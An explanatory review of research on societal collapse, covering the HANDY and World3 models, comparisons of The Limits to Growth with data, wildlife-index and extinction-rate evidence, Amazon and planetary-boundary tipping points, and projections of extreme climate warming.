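Motesharrei and colleagues first ran the model without elites. At the best extraction rate, the population rises smoothly to 75,000 and stays there. At 2.5 times that rate, the population overshoots, swings up and down, and settles at 48,000. Each person works the land harder, but nature settles at a stock of 20, which regrows by only 16 a year. At four times the best rate, the society repeatedly booms and crashes. At 5.5 times, people, nature and wealth all fall to zero and do not recover.

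Birth rates are fixed in the model, so only hunger can stop population growth. Even in the best outcome, the 75,000 people live on two-thirds of a subsistence diet and 3% of them die each year, although they have stored enough food to last ten years at that rate of consumption. Real farming societies, such as the Hittites, seldom had such large reserves. With smaller stores, hunger would start sooner and the population would have less time to overshoot.

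In simulations by Motesharrei and colleagues, inequality can cause collapse even at the best extraction rate. They set κ to 100 and started with an elite population of 0.001. For about 500 years the results look almost the same as in the society without elites. Hunger holds the commoners' numbers steady, but the elites are still well fed and their numbers grow by 2% a year. After 700 years there could be about a thousand elites, consuming as much as 100,000 commoners on land that can support only 75,000. The commoners starve, nobody is left to work, and the elites die too, while nature recovers completely.

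This shows that extreme inequality can make an otherwise sustainable society collapse, but only under the strict assumptions that elites never have fewer children, share more food or lose their status. Later researchers found that letting some elites become commoners can prevent the collapse. Motesharrei and colleagues also produced a stable unequal society by reducing the inequality factor κ to 10 and changing the birth rates. By their figures, commoners in that society live on a twelfth of a subsistence diet and 6.5% of them die each year, so "sustainable" means only that the population stops changing.

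Real societies also suffer wars and epidemics. *Modeling the effects of natural disasters, wars, and migrations on sustainability* (Patry, Morel and colleagues, 2024) adds random good and bad years to the version of HANDY without elites and runs each case 1,000 times. The team includes HANDY's creators. The paper concludes that the original results hold for shocks of up to about 10% of the population. This is more accurate for moderate extraction than for heavy extraction, where shocks of only about 3% prevented the total collapse in some runs.

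Motesharrei and colleagues describe HANDY as a tool for "thought experiments", but they also write that their unequal scenarios most closely reflect the world today. Patry and colleagues apply the model only to societies between the invention of farming and the Industrial Revolution. This is easier to defend, because HANDY has no fossil fuels and its creators assume that technology's effects on resource use cancel out.

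### Adding resources that do not renew

*The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (Badoual, Grammaticos and colleagues, 2026) presents an industrial-age variation of HANDY. The model has a single population with no elites, and tracks renewable resources, non-renewable resources and the reserves people have built up. It also limits how much each person can extract, however abundant the resources are.

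In the model, the outcome depends largely on whether people can extract enough renewable resources to meet their needs. If people can extract at most 1 unit of renewable resources each, a society that consumes 1.5 units per person collapses. One that consumes 1.05 declines so slowly that it could seem stable for a long time, and one that consumes 0.6 reaches a steady state. A larger initial stock of non-renewable resources makes the population peak higher and delays the collapse, but does not prevent it. Every stable society has used up its non-renewable resources and lives entirely on renewable ones.

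Extracting resources too fast can also be fatal. Badoual and colleagues tested whether a society on course for collapse could still save itself. Cutting the extraction of renewable resources by almost half allowed nature to recover, but people went on consuming too much and died out anyway. Halving consumption as well saved them, but would have failed if they had acted slightly later. Once the population had stabilised at a lower level, it could return to its old habits without collapsing.

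These results support early action, but we cannot use them to estimate how much time we have, because the model's time units do not correspond to years. According to the summary of the research, permanent environmental damage "inevitably" leads to collapse, but in one of the team's own test cases, this happens only if the damage is severe enough.

### World3 and *The Limits to Growth*

The best-known simulation of global collapse is World3. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led by Donella Meadows built it for the Club of Rome, a group of economists and scientists. The team's bestseller *The Limits to Growth* (1972) presented 12 scenarios for 1900 to 2100. World3 covers population, industrial capital, farming, non-renewable resources and pollution. It is much larger than HANDY, with 16 main variables and 80 fixed parameters by Roman's count.

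Two feedback loops drive growth. A larger population has more children, who become parents 15 to 30 years later. More factories produce more goods, some of which go into building more factories. Other loops restrain growth as farmland runs short, pollution harms crops and health, and resources become harder to extract.

In the "standard run", also called business as usual, industry uses up the most accessible resources first. It then has to put more and more capital into mines and wells, which leaves less for farms, hospitals and new factories. Industrial output falls, food production follows, and eventually death rates rise and the population shrinks. In the 2004 version, living standards stop rising around 2020 and fall sharply from about 2030.

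Larger reserves postpone this decline by less than one might expect, because consumption is growing exponentially. A stock that would last 100 years at today's rate of use lasts only 46 if use grows by 3% a year. Doubling the stock adds just 19 years. When Meadows and colleagues doubled the resources in World3, the economy grew for longer and then collapsed because of pollution.

### Comparing World3 with what happened

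Graham Turner compared the 1972 scenarios with real data in 2008, 2012 and 2014, and found that the standard run fitted best. *Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021) repeated the comparison with the newer version of World3. The article came out of Herrington's thesis, *Update to Limits to Growth* (published under the surname Branderhorst, 2020), which compares four scenarios with data on ten variables.

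| Scenario | Main assumption | Outcome | Variables on which it fitted best, including ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Historical averages continue | Collapse from resource depletion | 4 |
| Business as usual 2 | Twice the resources | Collapse from pollution | 6 |
| Comprehensive technology | Twice the resources and exceptionally fast innovation | Moderate decline as technology becomes costly | 7 |
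| Stabilised world | The same technology, smaller families and deliberate limits on industry | No collapse | 3 |

Herrington had expected business as usual to fit best again, but it came third. The two best-fitting scenarios lead to very different futures but do not diverge much until after 2020, so the data could not show whether to expect a sharp decline or a mild one.

A match between scenarios and data from before the scenarios diverge is weak evidence for what they project afterwards. Suppose you give the sharp decline a 30% chance and the mild one a 70% chance. If both scenarios fit the data up to 2020 equally well, those chances should stay the same, however closely they fit. The data do count against any model that fits them poorly, but a simple continuation of earlier trends might have matched them just as well. Some of the match was also to be expected, because the modellers had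 recalibrated World3 to data up to about 1990.

The most informative variables are those that should already have changed direction. Death rates were rising in all four scenarios, but the thesis found no rise in the real data. Actual food per person was also higher than in any scenario. These differences do not disprove World3, but they matter because food shortages and deaths are what make its projected decline a catastrophe.

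*Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) used an algorithm to adjust 35 of World3's parameters to better match about 50 years of data, which reduced the overall error by 18%. The recalibrated model still collapses because of resource depletion, with declines beginning between 2024 and 2030, but pollution peaks about 50 years later than in the standard run.

Some of the adjusted values are hard to believe. The share of people in the labour force rose from 75% to 102%, and the delay before pollution takes effect rose from 20 years to 116. An algorithm that can change 35 numbers may improve the fit without making the model more realistic. The error for human welfare was also about twice that of the standard run.

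Nebel and colleagues write that the timing of the peak is unreliable, partly because resources and pollution are the hardest sectors to measure. They also consider the model valid only while its variables are rising, since people would reorganise their economies and institutions in a collapse. The newsletter article *A New Calculation of Global Trends* nevertheless describes their work as a prediction of the date of collapse.

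### Criticisms and replies

Economists objected early that World3 has no prices. When copper becomes scarce, for example, its price rises, which encourages people to use less, recycle more, search for new deposits or switch to aluminium. Critics also thought the modellers underestimated innovation. In 1980 the ecologist Paul Ehrlich, who was not part of the World3 team, bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive over the following decade. Ehrlich lost, and many people took this as proof that *The Limits to Growth* was wrong. But Ehrlich would have won over some other ten-year periods, and World3 does not forecast metal prices.

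The modellers reply that growth still runs into another limit in several of their scenarios that assume very rapid innovation. This is a fair answer to the charge that they ignored technology. But they chose how fast technology improves and how much it costs, so the scenarios cannot show that real innovation will fall short.

The modellers' defenders argue that market prices leave out most environmental damage. Branderhorst cites an estimate that fossil fuel subsidies are worth 6.5% of global economic output. The economists' case about prices is therefore much stronger for metals than for climate change, since a factory owner pays for copper but often not for carbon dioxide. Jorgen Randers, one of the original modellers, later accepted that fossil fuels were more plentiful than the standard run assumed and suggested that greenhouse gases would halt growth instead. He may well be right, but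 his suggestion changes the cause of collapse in the standard run, the most famous scenario.

Other critics found that small changes to some parameters greatly altered the results. Turner repeated those changes and still got overshoot and collapse, and Nebel and colleagues got the same outcome in their own tests. Collapse therefore seems to be a robust feature of World3, although its timing varies with the parameters. But varying the parameters cannot show whether the equations are right, because if they omit a response that real societies would make, every run will share that error.

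World3 also treats the world as a single region, so its averages can hide a famine in one country and a surplus in another, and cannot show whether the surplus would reach the hungry. Nebel and colleagues accept this criticism and point to Earth4All, a 2022 model with separate regions and a measure of social tension. The Earth4All team no longer focuses on sharp declines. In their pessimistic scenario, "Too Little Too Late", wellbeing falls gradually as climate damage and social tensions grow.

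### From a possible mechanism to a forecast

In HANDY and World3, growth, limits and delay can lead to collapse without an invasion or a natural disaster. A society that has grown steadily for centuries is therefore not necessarily safe. To forecast a collapse, researchers would also need to show that the same feedbacks exist in the real world, measure their strength, and rule out factors outside the model that would change the outcome.

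In 1998 the economists James Brander and Scott Taylor built a model with two variables, people and resources, that reproduced the supposed population crash on Rapa Nui. Evidence from islanders' genomes now suggests that no crash of that severity happened. The model still describes a possible process, but its ability to reproduce the crash was not evidence that the crash occurred.

Large models are even easier to fit. Roman warns that detailed simulations of past societies can become sophisticated curve-fitting, because many combinations of settings may produce the same result. Badoual and colleagues make a similar criticism of World3 and prefer models small enough to understand completely. But a small model can leave out trade, migration or falling birth rates, any of which might prevent the collapse. A better test would be to set the parameters from independent evidence, then predict which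 of many societies collapsed and which survived.

In *Ensemble Kalman Inverse Parameter Estimation for Human and Nature Dynamics Two*, Karpovich (2023) tried to make HANDY's successor a forecasting tool by estimating its parameters statistically. The results suggest that current policies may cause the world's population to collapse by 2200, and that family planning, less inequality and a rapid expansion of renewable energy could prevent it. Nobody can check this projection yet, and the estimates are reliable only if the model's equations are.

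None of these simulations is good evidence about human extinction. The population in HANDY can fall to zero because everyone in a class has the same diet and chance of dying, and nobody can move away or live differently. Real survivors could fish, herd animals or farm abandoned land.

Data from the 2020s and 2030s will test World3 more stringently, because its main scenarios diverge in those decades. If industrial output and food per person are still rising in the late 2030s, the standard run will have been wrong about the decline. If they fall, researchers will still have to establish whether scarce resources were the cause, since a major war or financial crisis could produce the same curves.

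## Measurements of ecological decline

HANDY and World3 assume that a growing society can wear out the natural systems it depends on. Ecologists look for signs of this by counting animals, mapping forests and recording extinctions. People often cite their results to support four different claims: that nature is declining, that particular ecosystems may collapse, that the whole biosphere may tip into a different state, and that civilisation would fall as a result. The evidence is strong for the first claim and weaker for each one after it.

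### What wildlife indices measure

The most quoted number in this field comes from the Living Planet Index, which the Zoological Society of London runs with the conservation organisation WWF. According to WWF's *Living Planet Report 2026* (2026), monitored populations of mammals, birds, fish, reptiles and amphibians shrank by an average of 73% between 1970 and 2022. *A 73% average decline in wildlife populations* (Ritchie, 2026) explains that this figure is neither the share of the world's wildlife that has been lost, as newspapers often assume, nor the share of populations that are declining. Of the 35,803 populations in the index, 50% shrank, 43% grew and 7% were stable.

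The Living Planet Index uses a geometric mean to average proportional changes in population size. Suppose one population falls from 100 animals to 10 while another stays at 1,000. Their sizes are now 0.1 and 1 times what they were, so the average is √(0.1 × 1), or about 0.32, and the index drops by 68%. The total number of animals drops by only 8%, from 1,100 to 1,010. Because a geometric mean responds quickly to a steep decline in any population, *The utility of the Living Planet Index as a policy tool* defends the index as an early warning of extinctions. The index is a poor guide to how much food or clean water nature still provides.

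Toszogyova, Smyčka and Storch (2024), in *Mathematical biases in the calculation of the Living Planet Index*, found several ways in which the calculation exaggerates declines. One is that counting errors that cancel out in an arithmetic mean can still lower the index, which uses a geometric mean. Suppose a stable population of three animals is counted as three and then five in one pair of surveys, and as three and then one in another. The geometric mean of 5/3 and 1/3 is about 0.75, so the index records a false 25% decline. Leaving out populations with only two counts made the overall decline 14.3% smaller.

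The index also multiplies each year's average change by the previous year's value, so a few declines recorded in the 1970s, when data were scarce, lower the index in every later year. In one version, four counts of a single viper population represented all the reptiles and amphibians of Europe and northern Asia between 1974 and 1977. The index for the region's land animals and other wildlife ended 17% below its starting level with those four counts and 72% above it without them. The index no longer uses that viper population, but Toszogyova and colleagues say that single populations still represent whole groups elsewhere.

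The choice of weights matters even more. McRae, Deinet and Freeman (2017), in *The Diversity-Weighted Living Planet Index*, gave more weight to groups and regions with more species, which raised the estimated decline between 1970 and 2012 from 20% to 58%. This weighting is reasonable because researchers have monitored some groups and regions far more closely than others, but it also means that a small number of surveys in the species-rich tropics can strongly influence the global figure.

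None of this shows that wildlife is doing well, and Toszogyova and colleagues explicitly say they do not conclude that it is. WWF points to separate measures of extinction risk and of how much original biodiversity remains, which also show decline. The decline is therefore well established, but the figure of 73% depends heavily on how it is calculated. The index also leaves out insects and plants, which matter more to farming than most vertebrates do.

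### Extinction rates and the sixth mass extinction

WWF estimates that the current extinction rate is at least 100 times the rate before humans. The UK government assessment puts it at tens to hundreds of times the average of the past 10 million years. Palaeontologists, however, identify a mass extinction by the total loss of species rather than the rate. Each of the five mass extinctions that ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe removed more than 75% of species.

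If the background rate is one extinction per million species a year, a common estimate, 100 times that rate would remove about 1% of species per century. Losing 75% would then take around 14,000 years, which is very fast in geological terms but longer than people have been farming. It could happen much sooner if the rate rises. Anthony Barnosky and colleagues calculated in 2011 that if every threatened species died out within a century and losses continued at that pace, land vertebrates would lose 75% of their species in roughly 240 to 540 years.

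In a 2023 study of land vertebrates, the ecologists Gerardo Ceballos and Paul Ehrlich argued that the loss of whole genera (groups of closely related species) was accelerating rapidly and could lead to the collapse of civilisation. Wiens and Saban (2025), in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, examined all plants and animals with available assessments and found that 102 genera had died out since 1500, or 0.45% of those assessed. More than half were birds or mammals, and 76% had lived only on islands, where invasive species are the main cause of extinction. Losses peaked between the 1870s and the 1900s and have since slowed.

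These records are incomplete, and assessors have examined only 3% of the genera of arthropods, the group that includes insects. Assessors are also slow to declare a species extinct, so recent decades may look better than they were. Wiens and Saban partly checked for this delay by adding 37 genera that are "possibly extinct". This did not move the peak, but it made some decades between the 1960s and the 2000s look worse.

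Other scientists focus more on where the trend is heading. *Warming, thresholds and extinctions* compares the present with fossil evidence from earlier periods of rapid climate change and finds early warning signs similar to those of past mass extinctions. *Don't Forget the Past!* accepts that the term "sixth extinction" is sometimes disputed but considers losses on land on track to rival the big five. Wiens and Saban have the stronger case about losses so far, which fall far short of a mass extinction. But their data cannot rule one out over the coming centuries, because habitat loss and warming now threaten many species that have never lived on islands.

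They also dispute the link to civilisation. The loss of a bird found only on Mauritius is permanent and sad, but it is hard to see how it would affect harvests in India or Ukraine.

### The UK assessment of critical ecosystems

The UK government assessment, dated January 2026, is about particular ecosystems. Officials describe it as a national security document and "not a scientific report". It combines published research with expert judgement and covers a reasonable worst case, meaning a bad outcome that is plausible enough to plan for but not necessarily the most likely one.

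To choose the ecosystems, officials searched for global datasets and held five workshops with 81 biodiversity experts, who voted on the features that would matter most to Britain. The scale of the impact received the most votes, with 70. The other four were harm to people's quality of life, speed of collapse, intactness, and stores of carbon that could not recover by 2050. Six regions had at least three of the five features.

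| Region | "Realistic possibility" that collapse starts from | Time the change would take | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon rainforest | 2050 | 50–100 years | Low |
| Congo Basin | 2050 | Uncertain | Low |
| South East Asia: coral reefs | 2030 | 10 years | Medium |
| South East Asia: mangroves | 2050 | Uncertain | Medium |
| Himalayas | 2030 | 50–1,000 years | Medium |
| Boreal forests of Russia | 2030 | 40–100 years | Low |
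| Boreal forests of Canada | 2030 | 40–100 years | Low |

In British intelligence reports, "realistic possibility" means a chance of roughly 40% to just under 50%. Officials therefore think these collapses are slightly less likely than not to begin on the dates given, and they have low confidence in the timing. It is unclear whether the percentages apply to the real world or only to the worst-case scenario. The dates mark only the start of a collapse. If the Amazon began to collapse in 2050, the change would not be complete until 2100 at the earliest.

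In their headline judgement, officials have high confidence that every critical ecosystem is on a pathway to collapse. But when they explain their ratings, they attach that confidence to the finding that every critical ecosystem is *degrading*, and they say elsewhere that the pathway leads to collapse "if current rates of biodiversity loss continue". A forest can degrade for a long time without reaching a threshold, so the evidence for decline is stronger than the evidence for collapse. The selection of ecosystems also affects the finding, because an expert panel that looks for ecosystems prone to sudden change will tend to list ecosystems in danger.

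Officials have only moderate confidence in their estimates of the harm to people, and less in their estimates of the security risks. The assessment warns of hunger, migration and conflict over food and water, but does not predict the collapse of civilisation.

### How the Amazon could collapse

The Amazon has the best-known proposed mechanism. Moist air blows in from the Atlantic and falls as rain. Trees draw the water up and release it through their leaves, and the wind carries it further west, where it falls again. The Amazon researchers Thomas Lovejoy and Carlos Nobre wrote in 2018 that the forest produces about half of its own rainfall this way.

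Clearing trees in the east therefore reduces rain further west. As dry seasons lengthen, more trees die, sunlight dries out the forest floor, and fires spread into places that were once too damp to burn. Grasses move in and burn easily, so young trees have trouble growing back. With fewer trees, there is even less rain. Past some point, the process could continue without any more clearing and turn much of the basin into savannah.

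The UK government assessment puts the Amazon's tipping point at 20–25% deforestation, combined with higher temperatures and fires, and says that 17% of the forest has already gone. The range closely matches a judgement by Lovejoy and Nobre. Earlier models had suggested a threshold of about 40% from clearing alone, which they lowered to allow for warming and fire. Officials acknowledge that the true threshold could be higher or lower, and that we may already have crossed some thresholds without knowing it.

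Annual clearing in the Brazilian Amazon fell from about 13,000 km² in the year to July 2021 to 5,796 km² in the year to July 2025, according to Brazil's space agency, INPE. The original Amazon forest covered roughly 6 million km², so at the 2025 rate Brazilian clearing alone would take about 30 years to raise the share cleared from 17% to 20%. Clearing in Bolivia, Peru and Colombia shortens that time. INPE's figure also excludes most forest that fire and logging have thinned but not removed, and thinned forest releases less water and burns more easily.

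The Amazon forest might not change all at once. Bernardo Flores and colleagues estimated in 2024 that by 2050, 10% to 47% of it will face combinations of stresses, such as drought and fire, that could push it into a different state. The wide range reflects how much is still uncertain. Losing the forest in patches would still be a disaster for the people and species that live there, and would release a lot of carbon.

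### Planetary boundaries and the whole biosphere

The idea that the planet as a whole has safe limits is most closely associated with Johan Rockström and colleagues, who proposed nine planetary boundaries in 2009. The boundaries cover climate change, biodiversity, land use, fresh water, nitrogen and phosphorus, synthetic chemicals and plastics, ocean acidification, airborne particles, and the ozone layer. By 2023 human activity had crossed the first six. In September 2025 the *Planetary Health Check*, an update led by the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, added ocean acidification to the list of boundaries crossed.

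The researchers deliberately set each boundary on the safe side of the danger they suspect, so crossing one does not necessarily mean crossing a tipping point. A boundary is like a doctor's guideline for blood pressure, above which a heart attack becomes more likely but not certain. McLaughlin and Beck report that one team tightened the warming limit from 2°C to 1.5°C to make the outcome fairer for people, although the underlying tipping points had not changed. The same article cites Frank Biermann and Rakhyun Kim, who object that a small group of experts made such value judgements without input from governments or the public.

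For several boundaries, it is doubtful that a global threshold exists. Kareiva and Carranza, in *Existential risk due to ecosystem collapse* (2018), find little evidence that the proposed limit on species loss marks a threshold, and cannot imagine data that would locate one. Nitrogen pollution has created dead zones in the Gulf of Mexico, but much of Africa needs more nitrogen fertiliser to raise its harvests, so a single global figure combines places with too much nitrogen and places with too little. "Seven of nine boundaries crossed" means that people are putting heavy pressure on seven systems, not that those systems have tipped.

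In 2013 Barry Brook and colleagues argued that the biosphere on land was unlikely to tip as a whole, the way a lake can turn from clear to green. A savannah and a pine forest respond differently to the same pressure, and ecosystems on different continents are only weakly connected, so many local shifts would probably add up to a fairly smooth global change. The main exception to this weak connection is the atmosphere, since carbon from a dying forest warms every other ecosystem too. Kemp (2023), in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, reports early findings that abrupt ecological changes often trigger one another. The case for a planetary tipping point thus relies mostly on climate feedbacks, and is much weaker for the loss of species alone.

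### From damaged ecosystems to people

Ecological damage can bring down a society only if it reduces something people need faster than they can replace it. Researchers have proposed five main ways this could happen.

**Pollination.** Bees and other animals pollinate most kinds of fruit and vegetables, but wheat, rice and maize do not need them. The UN's scientific panel on biodiversity estimated in 2016 that losing all animal pollinators would reduce world crop production by 5–8%. Matthew Smith and colleagues (2015) calculated that poorer diets would then cause about 1.4 million extra deaths a year. That is about 0.02% of humanity, and no one expects every pollinator to disappear.

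**Fisheries.** Kareiva and Carranza write that the oceans supply close to 20% of the world's protein. In the UN report they cite, fish supply about 17% of *animal* protein, including farmed and freshwater fish, and less than 7% of all protein. Losing fisheries would hurt poor coastal countries most. When Newfoundland's cod stock collapsed and Canada closed the fishery in 1992, around 30,000 people lost their work, but they lived in a rich country that could support them. Dead reefs would also leave coasts more exposed to storms.

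**Soil.** Erosion is slow but hard to reverse, because soil can take centuries to form. Dan Evans and colleagues found in 2020 that about 16% of the conventionally farmed soils in their sample were thinning fast enough to be gone within a century. Farmers can slow the loss by ploughing less and keeping the ground covered, though they may not be able to afford these changes.

Winds carry moisture from the Amazon to farms in southern Brazil, Paraguay and Argentina, so losing the forest could damage harvests far outside it. This would also affect Britain, where South American soy makes up 18% of the animal feed produced. A shortage of rain is one of the more dangerous ways ecological decline could reduce harvests because, unlike the loss of pollinators, it affects every crop.

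**Disease.** A review of nearly 1,000 studies by Michael Mahon and colleagues (2024) found that biodiversity loss tends to increase infectious disease in wildlife, plants and people, while the growth of cities tends to reduce it. Animals that live close to people may also pass on new viruses, although McLaughlin and Beck call the suggested link between habitat loss and COVID-19 speculative. Coffee leaf rust, a crop disease, wiped out many Central American farmers' harvests between 2012 and 2014 and, by some estimates, displaced 373,000 people.

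All five routes lead to severe disruption, particularly for the poor. The greatest danger would come from several at once, especially if major farming regions failed together. UK officials judge it almost certain that losing two or more such regions would raise food prices significantly. They think an unprepared Britain, which imports 40% of its food, would be unlikely to maintain food security if countries began competing for supplies.

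Some writers go further and argue from the total value of nature. WWF calculates that about half of the world's economic output, or $58 trillion in 2023, depends on nature in some way. Kemp cites an estimate that ecosystem services were worth $125 trillion in 2011, more than the whole world economy. These totals show that we could not live without nature, which few people doubt, but they do not measure the effect of losing a tenth of it. For example, a city would empty within days if it lost all its water, but would probably only have to restrict water use if it lost 10%.

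Over the past half-century, people on average became healthier, richer and better fed while ecosystems deteriorated. Ciara Raudsepp-Hearne and colleagues called this the "environmentalist's paradox" in 2010. It is hard to reconcile with the expectation that ecological decline will soon bring down civilisation. Farming may matter more to welfare than everything else that nature provides, or technology may have made up for the losses. The harm may also take decades to appear, in which case these gains are no reassurance. The evidence does not yet rule out such a delay, and overshoot in the HANDY model also looks like prosperity at first.

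### Whether ecological breakdown threatens humanity

Kareiva and Carranza doubt that losing species would be an existential threat. They concede that losing 90% of species might be apocalyptic, but say that nobody predicts this. They see no mechanism by which losing even half of all species would end civilisation, partly because the number of species in any one place often stays about the same as newcomers replace those that die out. They also consider five other planetary boundaries unlikely to be existential: nitrogen, phosphorus, land use, airborne particles and chemical pollution. Polluted air and water do immediate, visible harm, which pushes governments to act. Britain, for example, passed clean-air laws after the London smog of 1952 killed about 12,000 people.

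The point about local species numbers is weaker than it looks. If a valley lost its native bee species and gained as many weed species, its count would stay the same, but farmers there would notice the difference. Much of the experimental evidence also comes from small plots, as Kareiva and Carranza note, and we may learn little from such plots about the loss of species across a continent. Even so, their argument means that anyone who predicts collapse has to describe how it would happen.

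The article classes climate change, the freshwater cycle and ocean acidification as existential risks because they involve feedbacks and long delays and affect supplies of food and water. But it defines "existential" as ending civilisation as we know it, "either regionally or globally". The fall of the Classic Maya cities would meet that definition, so the article is not evidence that any of the three could cause human extinction.

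Kemp writes that we do not know whether ecological breakdown could cause human extinction. Kemp thinks no single hazard is likely to kill everyone, so researchers should study how hazards combine and how well a society copes. Kemp imagines a world in 2075 that is 4°C warmer. NATO sprays particles into the upper atmosphere to block sunlight, international tensions rise, and a nuclear war follows. The war stops the spraying, and temperatures surge. New diseases spread from animals, and a modified smallpox virus has escaped from a laboratory. Fish stocks are too depleted to feed the survivors, who cannot rebuild industry because the easily reached fossil fuels are gone, and the last of them dies near Dunedin, New Zealand.

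Kemp calls the scenario speculative. It requires so many separate misfortunes that its probability must be very small, though other combinations could lead to the same outcome. Nuclear war and smallpox also account for much of the death toll. Kemp thinks an equal, cooperative society might have survived the same ecological conditions, so politics matters at least as much as nature in the scenario.

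The two works disagree less than their titles suggest. Both treat interacting stresses as the main danger, and neither describes how species loss alone could lead to human extinction. Kemp's more useful point is that ecological damage could matter *after* some other catastrophe. A few million survivors of a nuclear war would need fish, game, fertile soil and a tolerable climate far more urgently than people with supermarkets do, and they would have a worse chance if people had already depleted or damaged these before the war.

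## Projections of extreme climate change

Scientists know a good deal about how the climate responds to greenhouse gases, but much less about how societies would respond to an extreme climate. Arguments that warming could end civilisation depend on claims about both.

### How much warming to expect

Under current policies, the world is likely to be a little under 3°C warmer in 2100 than in the late nineteenth century. Climate Action Tracker, a research group that assesses national policies, gives a central estimate of 2.7°C in its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026). The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) gives 2.8°C, or 2.6°C if countries keep their pledges, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) gives 2.9°C. Small differences are to be expected because each team must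 decide how to extend policies that mostly run out around 2030.

Governments agreed in Paris in 2015 to try to limit warming to 1.5°C. UNEP now considers exceeding that limit unavoidable. In its most optimistic scenario, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C around mid-century and then declines. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that this would require a 45% cut in emissions by 2035, whereas current pledges would achieve 11–15%.

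All these estimates are medians, so actual warming is as likely to be higher as lower. If countries met their 2030 and 2035 targets but did nothing more, the median estimate would be 2.6°C, but Climate Action Tracker's *CAT Thermometer* gives a 10% chance of 3.5°C or more.

The most alarming projections used to come from a scenario called SSP5-8.5, in which the world burns far more coal than it does today. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes a new set of scenarios for the world's climate models and calls the emissions in SSP5-8.5 "implausible", citing cheap renewable energy, climate policies and recent emission trends. Hausfather ran the old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model.

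| Scenario | CO₂ emitted 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Central estimate of warming by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5 (old) | 7,600 | 4.7°C |
| SSP3-7.0 (old) | 5,140 | 3.7°C |
| High (new): governments abandon current climate policies | 3,820 | 3.3°C |
| Medium (new): current policies continue | 2,814 | 2.9°C |
| Very low (new): rapid cuts and removal of CO₂ from the air | 310 | 1.6°C |

Only part of this improvement is real progress. Projected warming under today's policies is about 1.7°C lower than under SSP5-8.5, and Hausfather attributes about 0.7°C of that difference to a drop in expected emissions. The rest is there because SSP5-8.5 was never likely, although researchers and journalists often presented it as "business as usual".

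Very high warming is also possible without very high emissions. Under the Medium scenario, warming has about a 3% chance of reaching 4°C by 2100 and a 25% chance by 2150. Under High, the chance of exceeding 4°C by 2150 is around 60%, and about a fifth of the simulations reach 5°C. Van Vuuren and colleagues do not assign probabilities to the scenarios, but they expect High to be less likely than the mid-range scenarios.

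### Climate sensitivity and its upper tail

Climate sensitivity is the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air, once the oceans have had time to warm in response. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, gives a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2.5–4°C.

A simple equation explains why high values are hard to rule out. Doubling carbon dioxide traps an extra F watts of heat per square metre. The planet warms until it loses that much more heat to space. If it loses an extra λ watts per square metre for each degree of warming, the sensitivity is

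S = F / λ.

F is about 3.9. If λ is 1.3, the sensitivity is 3°C. Scientists are unsure about λ mainly because they are unsure how clouds will change. If λ is 0.4 higher, at 1.7, the sensitivity falls by 0.7°C to 2.3°C. If it is 0.4 lower, at 0.9, the sensitivity rises by 1.3°C to 4.3°C. Symmetric uncertainty in λ therefore gives the sensitivity a longer tail on the hot side.

Kemp and colleagues give an 18% chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 4.5°C. This looks like the pessimistic end of the evidence, since scientists who carried out a major 2020 assessment put the chance at 6–18% in a summary for Skeptical Science.

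More recent evidence has made extreme warming look less likely, though not all of it agrees. During a warm period in the Pliocene, about three million years ago, the air held roughly as much carbon dioxide as it does now. Recent reconstructions put that period at 4°C warmer than pre-industrial times, up from 3°C, which seemed to imply a climate sensitivity of 4.8°C. Cooper, Armour and colleagues (2026), in *Paleoclimate pattern effects help constrain climate sensitivity and 21st-century warming*, argue that this comparison is misleading because the Pliocene also had smaller ice sheets and different vegetation. These concentrated the warming in the Southern Ocean and North Atlantic, where warming reduces low cloud and lets in more sunlight.

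Researchers ran five atmospheric models with the Pliocene's pattern of ocean temperatures, then with the pattern expected from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The Pliocene pattern amplified warming more in all five. After correcting for this, and for a similar effect in the last ice age, the researchers estimate a climate sensitivity of 2.8°C, with a 90% range of 2.1–4.0°C. The correction is persuasive because its direction is the same in every model, but its size is uncertain, partly because there is little Pliocene data from the Southern Ocean.

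The Earth's energy imbalance, the gap between the heat it absorbs and the heat it loses, averaged 0.79 watts per square metre in 2006–2018 and 1.12 in 2013–2025. Carbon Brief's *Guest post* notes that the imbalance has recently grown faster than climate models projected. *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates* (Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) concludes that future warming may be greater than earlier studies of past trends implied. However, two decades is a short record, and natural variability can distort it.

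Extreme warming matters even if it is unlikely, because harm probably rises much faster than temperature. As an invented example, suppose there is a 95% chance of 3°C of warming, which would kill 10 million people, and a 5% chance of 5°C, which would kill a billion. The expected number of deaths is 59.5 million, and a study that considered only the most likely outcome would leave out the 50 million that come from the unlikely one.

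One possible surprise, outside the usual range of projections, is the breakup of low ocean clouds. In a model that ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe, this happens when carbon dioxide reaches about 1,300 parts per million, and it adds another 8°C of warming. In 2022, Kemp and colleagues thought the world could approach such levels by 2100. That now seems much less plausible, because if a little over half of the carbon dioxide emitted in the High scenario stayed in the air, the level in 2100 would be around 700 parts per million.

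### The four routes in *Climate Endgame*

*Climate Endgame*, by Kemp and colleagues, argues that researchers have neglected warming of 3°C or more, which it calls extreme climate change. It gives four reasons to think such warming could cause a global catastrophe, defined as one that kills a quarter of humanity.

The geological record is good evidence that warming can devastate life on Earth in the long run, but it is little help in predicting whether governments will fail this century. Changes in climate contributed to all five mass extinctions, and by 2100 the carbon that people have released may exceed levels that triggered earlier extinctions. However, some of the stresses behind those extinctions built up over thousands of years. Changes in climate also contributed to the collapse or transformation of some past societies, but ancient droughts did not affect all states alike. Some fell,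 while others survived or even expanded.

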